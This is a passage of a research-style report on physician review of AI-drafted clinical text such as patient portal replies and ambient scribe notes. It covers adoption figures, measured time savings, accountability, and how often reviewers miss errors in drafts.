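# Physician Review of AI-Drafted Clinical Content: Speed, Patient Safety and Accountability

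## What AI drafts in health care and who signs it

AI-drafted clinical content is medical text that a large language model writes and a clinician checks before anyone acts on it. A large language model is an AI system trained on text to write new text in answer to a request. Hospitals and medical practices use these models to draft replies to patients, consultation notes and discharge instructions, and some also use them on the guidelines and protocols their staff follow. The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve the AI's output before it takes effect. The World Medical Association's Porto statement (WMA, 2025) sets a stricter "physician-in-the-loop" principle, under which that person must be a licensed physician who keeps final authority over every output that shapes a patient's care.

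Much of the demand for AI drafts comes from patient portal messages, which patients and care teams exchange inside the electronic health record. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that nearly 90% of American health systems now have a portal. Annual messages per active patient rose from 0.99 in 2020 to 2.50 in 2025, according to a large JAMA study summarised in AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026). Office visits rose by 17% over the same years, so the messages added to clinicians' existing work, and clinicians answer most of them unpaid.

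### One message, step by step

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) examined 919 replies that 100 clinicians sent over 16 weeks in 2024. The study describes the software's steps in some detail. One example includes the AI draft and subsequent reply to a patient of the University Medical Center Groningen, in the Netherlands, who had just had stomach flu and was due to send in a stool sample.

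First, a small model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, sorted each incoming message into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. The record system, made by Epic, then assembled a prompt, the text given to a model. The prompt contained standing instructions for that category, the patient's message, and selected items from the chart, such as age, allergies, the medication list and future appointments. A larger model, GPT-4, used the prompt to write a draft. The clinician saw the message and the draft together and chose to start from the draft or from a blank reply. No one could send the draft to the patient before it was reviewed.

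The two-sentence AI draft about the stool sample confirmed that norovirus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and recommended waiting until that period had passed. The clinician's reply advised waiting four weeks, named the test (calprotectin, a marker of inflammation in the gut), explained that a high value might lead to further cultures, and wished the patient well. The AI draft was plausible enough that a hurried reviewer could easily have sent it.

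A draft can reflect only what the software puts into the prompt, and early systems put in little. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) lists what the model received during a pilot at Ohio State University in 2023 and 2024, when Epic's tool still ran on GPT-3.5. For a general message, the model received the patient's preferred name, pharmacy, age, allergies and future appointments. It received medication lists and recent test results only if the software had classed the message as clerical. The hospital set these limits because of privacy, the price of each extra piece of text and the time the model was allowed to take. If a patient asked whether a new tablet might be causing a rash, the model would probably have drafted a reply without the medication list.

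Newer designs retrieve more patient information before drafting a reply. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses Generated by Epic*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) tested one at Mayo Clinic in which one model searches the hospital record and the radiotherapy database for relevant facts and a second writes the reply. Six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages from early 2026 without knowing which system had written each draft. On a five-point scale of overall quality, Epic's own drafts averaged 2.95, and drafts from two versions of the Mayo design averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The team excluded messages that depended on information the models could not access, which probably raised all three scores.

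Once the clinician approves the text, the system sends and files it. The record can also keep the wording the clinician discarded. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) draws on 146,681 exchanges at Stanford for which the system had stored the patient's message, the first draft and the clinician's final reply. Researchers can compare the draft with the final reply to see what reviewers changed.

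The reviewer does not have to be a physician. WashU says that at BJC HealthCare and its partner medical school, a physician or another member of the care team edits or discards each draft, and the live trials that Hu and colleagues reviewed included nurses, medical assistants and clinical pharmacists. The WMA's principle is therefore stricter than ordinary practice. Some drafts are never used. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* found that the software drafted a reply to every incoming message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

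### Notes, discharge papers and protocols

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, breaks its work into stages. A microphone in a phone, tablet or laptop captures the conversation. Speech recognition converts the audio into a transcript and tries to identify who spoke each line. A language model then turns the transcript into a note in the format the clinic wants, and the clinician reviews, corrects and signs it.

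Each stage works only from the output of the stage before it, so an early omission or error carries through to the end. A swelling that the doctor saw but never mentioned aloud will be missing from the draft. If the software assigns a line to the wrong speaker, the doctor's question about chest pain can become the patient's complaint of chest pain. The reviewer was in the room and remembers the conversation, an advantage that the reviewer of a portal message lacks.

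Discharge documents draw on the record of a whole hospital stay, much of which other people wrote. Epic's software drafts the "hospital course", the account of what happened between admission and discharge, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI roadmap, previews Factory to build and orchestrate AI agents*. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which physicians edited AI drafts of discharge summaries and referrals for six simulated patients, with no clear gain in speed. AI also drafts the short comments that explain test results to patients. Epic says care teams at one health system, Memorial Hermann, have written more than 55,000 of these with its tool.

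When AI drafts guidelines and protocols, it works from published studies or existing protocols rather than a single patient's chart. A panel or hospital committee reviews the draft, and the approved text then guides the care of everyone it covers. A missed error in a protocol can therefore affect hundreds of patients before anyone notices, compared with one patient for an error in a portal reply.

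All of these paths end in sign-off, the recorded act by which a clinician (or, for a protocol, a panel) approves a draft and becomes answerable for it. For patient records under Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people, that act is a signature, which does not record how long the signer spent reading. The agency that runs Medicare clarified in 2025 that a physician or other practitioner must sign records that AI or dictation software has transcribed, according to LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*. A 2012 notice about human scribes from the Medicare contractor CGS Medicare explains that, by signing, the physician affirms that the note "adequately documents the care provided".

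### How common the drafts are

The American Medical Association (AMA) press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports that 81% of physicians "use AI in their practices", up from 38% in 2023. The survey itself, AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), labels the 81% "any awareness or use". Of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question, 72% picked at least one of 17 listed uses that they currently incorporate into their practice, and another 9% were unsure which AI uses their practice offered. Physicians could not give that second answer in 2023, so the closest comparison is 38% then with 72% now, which is still nearly a doubling. All these figures are self-reported.

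Much of that use does not involve writing text for patients. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care. Drafting replies to portal messages was at 19%, up from 9% in 2024.

Hospitals report much higher numbers. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 American hospitals and found that 77% used generative AI, the kind that produces new text. The year before, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, had arrived at 31.5%. The title of the earlier paper limits it to AI built into the record system, and the 2025 figure for that narrower group is 61%, so the fairer comparison is probably from 31.5% to 61%. Here are the two surveys side by side, with the caveat that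 their categories only roughly match:

| Kind of draft | Physicians, early 2026 | Hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to portal messages | 19% | 42% |
| Visit notes | 28% (with charts and billing codes) | 73% (ambient documentation) |
| Discharge documents | 30% (with care plans and progress notes) | 34% (summaries for patients) |
| Chart summaries | 28% | 33% (for nursing handoff) |

A hospital counts as a user if its survey respondent reported the tool in use there, even if most of its doctors never use it. That explains part of the gap between the columns. The survey also found patient-facing chatbots at 32% of hospitals. These differ in that the patient normally reads the output without a clinician reviewing it first.

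Clinicians in Groningen started from the AI draft for 58% of their replies, but kept more than about a tenth of its wording in only 227 of 919 replies, roughly a quarter. Heavy editing seems to be normal. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots, clinicians had to change nearly all drafts before sending them.

### Three meanings of "accountable"

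Hospitals and software companies often reassure patients that a clinician remains accountable for whatever the AI drafts. Accountability can mean professional duty, legal liability or the practical ability to prevent an error, and a clinician can have one without the others.

Professional duty is what the profession expects of its members. The WMA holds that final responsibility for diagnosis and therapy must always lie with the physician, however much AI was used. In June 2026, the AMA's delegates similarly voted for policies that keep AI under physician oversight (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026).

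Legal liability concerns who answers in court, and who pays, when a patient is harmed. The WMA wants it to be "shared and proportional" among developers, health care organisations and physicians, according to each one's part in designing, deploying and using the system. Physicians are uneasy about their own liability. When the AMA asked them to rank seven regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI, they ranked clear liability frameworks first.

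A reviewer's practical ability to prevent an error depends on what they can see, how much time they have and how alert they stay. Clinicians in Groningen could not see the prompts, so they could not tell from the draft alone which parts of the chart the model had received. Kuhn points out that reviewers are less inclined to give a note the scrutiny it needs when it reads as fluently as one written by a colleague, and that omissions are easy to miss.

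There is also automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information should raise doubt. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research and says fluent AI text may well make the tendency worse, though it found no study that had tested this directly. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. If that holds for AI drafts, reviewers will rely on them most when a proper check would take longest.

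A physician who signs an AI draft takes on full professional duty for it and some, perhaps most, of the liability, but signing doesn't make the physician better able to spot mistakes in it.

### Checking uses up the time that drafting saves

The central difficulty with all of this is one of arithmetic. The time a draft saves is the time the clinician would have needed to write the text alone, minus the time spent reading the draft, verifying its facts and correcting it:

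time saved = writing alone − (reading + verifying + correcting)

Drafts from better models need less correction. The Mayo clinicians judged that about 70% of the drafts from the newer design needed no editing, compared with about 28% of Epic's. But Cao and colleagues warn that less editing does not necessarily mean less work, because someone may still have to check the facts about the patient and the clinical advice before the reply goes out.

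A hypothetical example shows how much the time saved depends on whether the clinician checks the draft. Suppose a reply takes three minutes to write unaided, two to look things up in the chart and one to type. With a perfect draft, the clinician reads for half a minute and still spends two minutes in the chart, saving half a minute. A clinician who trusts the draft without opening the chart saves two and a half minutes. Two of those minutes come from skipping the check, and the temptation to skip it presumably grows as the inbox fills.

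In an early pilot at Ohio State, two of the six physicians dropped out, and the other four all voted against adopting the tool because reviewing and editing the drafts added to their mental load. In an early trial in Groningen, clinicians who kept much of the draft spent less time composing but more time reading beforehand, so their total time hardly changed. Both trials used models that are now old, and better drafts have since made correcting easier.

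The time spent verifying is harder to reduce. Much of this work is not extra, since a clinician who writes unaided has to look up the same facts, but that means a draft that still needs a full check saves little besides typing. The typing saved is also small. In Groningen, the median reply that a clinician started from a blank page was 34 words long.

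## How much time AI drafts save

Electronic health records record the time of every click, so researchers can work out how long a clinician spent on a message or a note. They can also ask clinicians how much time the software saves them, but these estimates tend to be higher than the savings measured from the logs. The logs show almost no time saved on AI-drafted replies to patients. They do show a saving for ambient scribes, usually well under half an hour a day.

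### Replies to patients

Hu and colleagues reviewed seven trials of message drafts in live record systems, and only one randomised its clinicians. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues ran that trial at UC San Diego in the summer of 2023 and reported it in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (2024). They randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to receive AI drafts either immediately or three weeks later. Another 70 physicians in the same departments continued without drafts.

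The team timed 10,679 replies over nine weeks. They measured reading time from opening the message to clicking a reply button, and reply time from that click to sending. Access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and reply length by 17.9%. Reply time fell by 5.9%, which could easily be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from a 16.6% fall to a 6.2% rise).

These changes amount to only a few seconds. Before the drafts arrived, physicians in the first group typically spent 26 seconds reading and 70 seconds replying. At those speeds, the drafts added about six seconds of reading and removed perhaps four seconds of writing. The averages include replies for which the physician ignored the draft, which seems right because a draft can add reading time even when the physician doesn't use it.

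One exchange shows the effort that went into editing. A patient wrote that their knee had improved but their elbow hurt. The 103-word AI draft suggested a possible X-ray or physical therapy. The physician rewrote it in 59 words, keeping the opening sentence about the knee, explaining that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury, and asking to examine the elbow first.

The Groningen study measured a similar trade-off in seconds. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues grouped the replies by how the clinician started writing and how much of the draft remained. All figures below are medians, so the parts do not add up to the totals.

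| How the clinician replied | Replies | Seconds before starting | Seconds writing | Total seconds | Words sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 390 | 34 | 88 | 157 | 34 |
| From the draft, keeping under a tenth of it | 302 | 54 | 100 | 171 | 37 |
| From the draft, keeping a tenth or more | 227 | 53 | 74 | 153 | 54 |

Total time differed by four seconds between replies written from scratch and replies that made good use of a draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Replies that started from a draft but dropped nearly all of it took the longest, and they outnumbered those that made good use of one.

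The comparison has weaknesses. Clinicians chose when to use the draft, so the three groups probably contain different kinds of message. To remove interruptions, the team also excluded cases where the clinician spent more than ten minutes before starting the reply or more than six minutes writing it. That may have removed some replies that needed a long search through the chart, where a good draft could matter most.

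Stanford's pilot (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*) had similar results. Hu and colleagues report that its 162 clinicians used the drafts 20% of the time on average, with no change in reading or writing time. Across all 23 studies in their review, Hu and colleagues found no strong evidence of time savings, though clinicians in several studies felt faster. In one primary care pilot, 41% of surveyed clinicians thought the drafts could cut their inbox time, and 72% thought the drafts could reduce mental load.

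All seven live trials used GPT-4, so these timings describe the software of 2023 and 2024.

### What the Dartmouth study measured

In a July 2026 press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth warned that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. The underlying paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), is large and careful, but the researchers did not time anyone, and no physician edited a draft on the job.

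The team collected about 146,000 patient messages, each with the clinician's reply, from a rural health system's portal between 2020 and 2024. They used 144,000 of these pairs to train models and built three test sets, of 300, 100 and 300 messages, from the remainder. Paid clinicians wrote new replies for two of the sets. The third kept the clinicians' original replies.

Language models then drafted replies to the same messages. Another model, acting as a judge, went through each clinician's reply sentence by sentence and looked for matching content in the draft. Anything missing from the draft counted as an expected addition, and anything in the draft without a match counted as an expected deletion. This gives two shares: recall (R), the part of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains, and precision (P), the part of the draft that the clinician would keep. The team combined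 them into one score for each draft:

edit score = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The best commercial model tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an average recall of 0.43 and precision of 0.20. To turn its draft into the reply they would have written, a clinician would therefore have to delete about four-fifths of the draft and add more than half of the reply. Gemini's average score was 0.26, and a much smaller model trained by Seegmiller and colleagues reached 0.25. They interpret these scores as a 25–26% reduction in editing.

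For 40 of the messages, the researchers also used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, which scored 0.24. By this measure, the best AI drafts were about as useful as a colleague's reply, and much of the apparent editing burden arises because competent clinicians answer the same message differently. Few clinicians would rewrite a good draft until it matched what they would have written without it. The 26% measures resemblance and can't be converted into minutes saved.

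Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but such questions appeared in 2% of drafts from models without special prompting or training. Those drafts included a medical assessment 89% of the time and a treatment plan 82% of the time, compared with 34% and 19% for clinicians' replies. In an example from Dartmouth's release, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might call for a change in diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Fixing a draft like that takes little typing, but the physician has to think the case through from the beginning.

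The release also includes time estimates from Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author. He says colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages, and guesses that the benefit would become substantial only if physicians edited less than 30% of a draft. Dartmouth leaves measuring actual editing time to future work, and Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) also notes that the release reported no prospectively measured clinician time.

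### The accountability paradox

Drafts that need only light editing may not save time either. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested software that drafts reports on how well patients with long-term illnesses are keeping to their treatment. The model drafts each report from medication lists, readings from home devices and a short dialogue with the patient. On a single page, the physician sees each passage beside a chart of the data behind it, edits the text in place and approves it.

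Physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the text and found no safety-critical problems. Yet they rated the time and effort saved at an average of 4.79 on a ten-point scale, where 5 meant no different from writing the report by hand. Writing a report by hand typically takes at least 15 minutes. Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox". Because the physician answers for the report, the physician has to verify all of it, however accurate the draft is. That verification takes as long as ever, even though making the corrections takes almost no time.

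The pilot had only three physicians and 24 cases. The physicians rated the time saved at 4.00, 5.00 and 5.38. These ratings are impressions. Zhang and colleagues write that review took about as long as manual work, but they did not time it. The questionnaire had no question about why the physicians checked everything. Fear of liability is one plausible reason. Another is that 14 of the 24 cases were urgent, and most doctors would read drafts for urgent cases closely, whoever wrote them.

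Still, clinicians in other studies usually feel they save more time than the logs show, whereas only one of these three rated the time saved above 5, and that difference was not statistically significant. The pilot also casts some doubt on Burdick's 30% threshold, because these physicians edited far less than that and on average reported no saving.

### Visit notes

Ambient scribes have a better record than message drafts, probably because the clinician has just heard the conversation and can check much of the note from memory. Researchers have also tested scribes more rigorously, with three randomised trials published in 2025 and 2026.

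The largest trial, run at UCLA and reported in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes for two months. Nabla cut the time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group. DAX made no significant difference (a 1.7% fall).

UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that average time per note in the Nabla group fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. It also fell by 18 seconds in the control group, which had no scribe. The scribe therefore accounts for roughly 23 seconds a note, or just under eight minutes over a day of 20 visits. A before-and-after comparison without the control group would have made the saving look nearly twice as large. Physicians used Nabla in only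 about 30% of visits, so the saving on each note it drafted was probably greater than 23 seconds.

The University of Wisconsin trial was smaller and longer. According to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, 66 physicians and advanced practice providers (clinicians such as nurse practitioners) started using the scribe in three randomly chosen waves of 22. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that over 24 weeks, they spent 0.36 fewer hours (about 22 minutes) a day on documentation, and their combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) states that the scribe's maker, Abridge, did not fund the trial.

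Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) randomised 160 clinicians at Duke to try two scribes in alternating order. HIStalk reports that 136 remained in the survey analysis and that one product did notably better than the other on satisfaction and note time. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* (Sucharitrak, 2026) adds that burnout fell during the trial. A crossover between two scribes is better suited to ranking products than to measuring how much time either saves over typing, but its result fits with UCLA's finding that the choice of product matters.

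A much larger, non-randomised study in JAMA compared 1,809 clinicians who had adopted scribes with almost 6,800 who had not, at five American academic health systems. Pennic (2026) reports that for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes documenting and 13.4 fewer minutes in the record overall. TechTarget reports larger documentation savings of 26.9 minutes for primary care clinicians and 27.3 minutes for clinicians who used the scribe in at least half their visits. However, these frequent users chose to use the scribe that often, probably because it suits their work.

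Time savings depend on the setting and on what the AI is compared with. In one emergency department, physicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section per adult patient with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. Simulations show much larger savings than clinics do. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care clinicians with an AI scribe spent 69.1% less time documenting simulated visits, but the visits were not significantly shorter. UCLA's 9.5% is a better guide to what a hospital should expect.

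### Felt time and logged time

A study at Hawaii Pacific Health shows how much clinicians' impressions of time saved can differ from the logs. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) followed 79 clinicians through a three-month pilot of Abridge. Many believed it saved them hours every week. Before the pilot, 25 said they spent at least eight hours a week in the record outside clinic hours, and afterwards only six did.

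The logs of the 45 heaviest users show that they spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes. Their work outside normal hours fell from 27.5 to 23.9 minutes per scheduled day, a change that was not statistically significant. Even the 27.5 minutes before the pilot adds up to little more than two hours in a five-day week. The survey covered everyone and the logs covered only the heavy users, but heavy users ought to have saved the most time, which makes the gap between the survey and the logs harder to explain.

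Harvey and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have misjudged the time, or that the scribe reduced their mental load, which they experienced as saving time. Average scores for the mental demand of writing notes fell by 46%, and scores for feeling rushed fell by 58%.

### Where the saved time goes

Clinicians use some of the saved time to see more patients. Adopters in the JAMA study delivered 0.49 more visits a week, and those who used the scribe in at least half of their visits delivered about one more. The employer gains from the extra billing, and a patient gets an earlier appointment. But a clinician with 40 scheduled hours saves an average of about 80 minutes of documentation a week, and half a visit takes perhaps ten or fifteen minutes, so most of the saved time goes to something other than extra visits.

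Clinicians would presumably like the time saved to reduce their evening work, but the evidence that it does is mixed. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a before-and-after study in six health systems, found less after-hours documentation. Sucharitrak puts the reduction at about 11 minutes a day, but the study had no control group. Sucharitrak also notes that in cohort studies after-hours note time fell only in some subgroups. The Hawaiian reduction of under four minutes a day may not be a real effect.

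With message drafts, any time saved on typing seems to go into longer replies. In Groningen, replies that kept much of the draft were about 60% longer than those written from scratch. Patients may benefit from fuller, warmer answers, and some San Diego physicians said they liked the empathic tone, but neither team asked patients whether they preferred the longer replies. AI scribes also lengthen notes, by 7% among heavy users in Hawaii, which gives every later reader of the chart more to read.

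Patients might also gain a more attentive doctor, though those surveyed reported little change. The clinicians in Hawaii rated their ability to give patients undivided attention at 4.1 out of 5 on average, up from 3.5. Among patients of clinicians who used the tool heavily, the share who said the clinician definitely listened carefully rose from 92.6% to 93.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

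If a clinic hands the checking of drafts to nurses or medical assistants, physicians' logged time can fall even when the clinic as a whole has saved none. Sucharitrak calls this "displacement of burden". Most timing studies concentrate on physicians and would miss it.

### Lower effort as a benefit in its own right

The UCLA trial offers the clearest evidence that AI drafts can reduce effort without saving time. Physicians with DAX saved no significant time on their notes, but their task load dropped by 39.9 points on a 400-point scale compared with the control group, slightly more than the drop with Nabla (31.7). Their exhaustion scores also improved by 0.32 on a four-point scale. Stanford's message pilot had a similar pattern, with task load down from 61.3 to 47.3 and no change in time. Editing a rough draft may be less tiring than writing from scratch at the end of a clinic, even if it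 takes as long.

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) pooled the research and found moderate-certainty evidence that scribes reduce mental workload, but only low-certainty evidence on burnout. Three before-and-after studies together suggest that the odds of burnout roughly halve with scribes, but the effect in a new clinic could range from a very large improvement to a marked worsening. In the six-system study, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. In Hawaii, it fell from 59.5% to 50.6% over three months, a drop that could be due to chance.

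These are self-reports by people who knew they had the new tool, and most had volunteered to try it, so enthusiasm probably explains some of the improvement. A modest, lasting drop in effort would still be worthwhile, because burnout drives clinicians out of the profession. Sucharitrak also cites a survey of more than 6,500 American physicians in which those with burnout had more than double the risk of a recent significant medical error. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* quotes Rebecca Mishuris, who co-wrote the JAMA study, as saying that the minutes saved are unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout. For scribes, reducing effort and burnout may well be a better reason to buy the software than saving time.

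Checking a draft properly takes effort. A clinician who finds notes less demanding may be typing less or checking less, and a task-load questionnaire gives the same score for both. UCLA's physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally" appeared in their scribes' notes, so the notes did need checking. None of the 21 studies that Gong and colleagues reviewed used a validated measure of automation bias or of the burden of verification, so their results cannot show whether the work felt easier because clinicians typed less or because they checked less.

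## How often drafts are wrong and reviewers notice

How safe a reviewed draft is depends on how often the software makes a harmful error and on the catch rate, the share of harmful errors that reviewers notice and correct:

harmful drafts approved = harmful drafts written × (1 − catch rate)

If 7% of drafts contain an error that could seriously harm a patient and reviewers catch a third of those, about 4.7% of drafts, or roughly one in 21, are sent with such an error still in them. The two figures come from separate small simulations, so the result is only a rough guide. A hospital needs to know both figures to tell how well its review process protects patients.

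### Four kinds of error

Some drafts contain invented facts. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. In one consultation, a patient with chest pain answered a question about allergies, but the answer was inaudible on the recording. One scribe's note listed a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin, a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack.

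An omission leaves out something a later reader needs. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at the University of California, Davis, rated errors in their own AI scribe drafts from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk). One draft left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication, and the physician rated this omission 4.

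Outdated information gets into drafts because medical guidance changes after a model's training ends. For example, a draft reply might repeat COVID-19 vaccination advice that health authorities have since replaced.

The last kind of error is misjudged urgency. For example, a parent describes a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that needs hospital treatment, and the draft gives general advice about stomach viruses.

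These categories overlap. The reply about the child, for example, also omits the instruction to seek care at once. Many ordinary slips fit none of the four, as when a scribe turned Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, into cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet.

In principle, omissions are the hardest errors to see. A reviewer who sees a false aspirin allergy on the screen only has to recognise that it is wrong, but noticing a missing symptom requires remembering that the patient mentioned it. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* and add that remembering gets harder if the clinician reviews notes after seeing several patients. At UC Davis, physicians typically assessed a draft about four hours after the visit. With a portal message, the missing fact may be in a part of the chart that the reviewer has not opened.

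The rest of the text also makes an omission harder to notice. Topaz, a researcher quoted in The Hospitalist, points out that a note with an omission still reads coherently. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues found that about a third of the facts in clinical notes appeared in more than one place. A scribe can therefore leave an examination finding out of its proper section but still refer to it in the diagnosis further down, and a reader may never notice the omission.

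### Twenty physicians and four planted errors

Joshua Biro and colleagues tested reviewers directly in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. They recruited 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician worked through 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, edited the replies as they saw fit and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

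- a typing error in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- the child with diabetic ketoacidosis, whose symptoms the draft put down to a stomach bug

PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that its 20 physicians missed, on average, about two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and just one physician corrected all four. Between 13 and 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. Only five addressed the one about the child.

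Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft without changing a word, and at least 13 in total missed its error. At least four physicians per draft must therefore have edited the text but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as evidence of careful review would overlook these cases.

In a survey after the exercise, 95% of the same physicians said the drafts were helpful, 90% trusted them, 75% judged them safe to use and 70% thought them accurate. Clinicians' own judgment that the drafts are safe is evidently unreliable.

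Fox and colleagues note that physicians in the simulation caught a quarter to a third of both the plainly wrong statements and the omissions, which doesn't suggest that omissions are especially hard to catch. But with two errors of each type and 20 reviewers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The omissions were also easier to catch than those in visit notes, because the warning signs were presumably in the patient's message, which the physician could reread. Another study cited by Fox and colleagues found that clinicians who had the source document beside them caught about half of the omissions.

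The sample was small, with only twenty physicians from one region. They may have checked less carefully than they would at work because no real patient was at risk, or more carefully because researchers would examine their answers. Even so, a true catch rate near one third would be far too low for review to be the main protection against dangerous drafts.

### GPT-4 in 2023, and newer models

The best-known early study of edited drafts, *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), took place in 2023 at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. GPT-4 generated 100 realistic scenarios in which a patient with cancer asks about a symptom, and an oncologist checked and edited them. GPT-4 also drafted the replies. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages themselves, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send. Each handled 26 scenarios, for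 a total of 156 assessments.

Mass General Brigham reported that the physicians considered 58% of the drafts acceptable without editing. In 11 assessments (7.1%), they saw a risk of severe harm if the draft went out unedited, and in one, a risk of death. GPT-4 usually got the medical facts right in these drafts. Most of the harm would have come from misjudging how urgent the problem was or failing to make that clear to the patient.

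The edited replies stayed close to GPT-4's drafts in both length and clinical content. The drafts averaged 169 words and the edited replies 160, while replies that physicians wrote on their own averaged 34. The drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the physicians' own replies and were less likely to tell the patient to come in. The edited replies did not differ significantly in content from the drafts, but they differed clearly from what physicians wrote unaided.

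Different physicians' replies also became more alike. Agreement on clinical content rose from 0.10 when they wrote alone to 0.52 when they edited a draft, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Chen and colleagues describe this as greater consistency, which is a benefit when the draft is right. They also suspect that physicians adopted the model's assessment of the patient rather than using the draft to express their own.

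GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer systems write better drafts. In the 2026 Mayo Clinic comparison, the newer designs beat Epic's drafts most clearly on completeness and empathy. Cao and colleagues found smaller differences in correctness, and the clinicians still had occasional concerns about the clinical recommendations. The Dartmouth study also used more recent models than the Boston one. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the Dartmouth models' drafts left out follow-up questions and often relied on irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

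Models' medical knowledge has improved a good deal. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5, released in 2025, correctly answered 92.7% of 2,207 multiple-choice dermatology questions. GPT-5 scored 77.1% on 437 open-ended questions drawn from case reports published after its training ended, and 80.5% when it could search guidelines, textbooks and other case reports. But the Boston physicians worried mainly about urgency, and even a model with extensive medical knowledge can misjudge urgency if it drafts a reply without first finding out whether the pain has spread or the child is drinking. Dangerous drafts are probably less common than in 2023, though none of these results provides a figure comparable to the 7%.

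### Errors in scribe notes

Researchers have counted errors in scribe notes more often than in message drafts, and their results vary widely. Biro's group had medical residents read 11 scripted visits aloud to two commercial scribes and look for mistakes in the notes. At UC Davis, 31 physicians assessed drafts from their own clinics during a two-month pilot in 2024. Fox and colleagues used AI reviewers to check notes that three scribes had written, mostly in August 2026.

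| Study | Draft notes | Who looked for errors | Notes with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 44, from scripted visits | Residents who had read the scripts | 70% |
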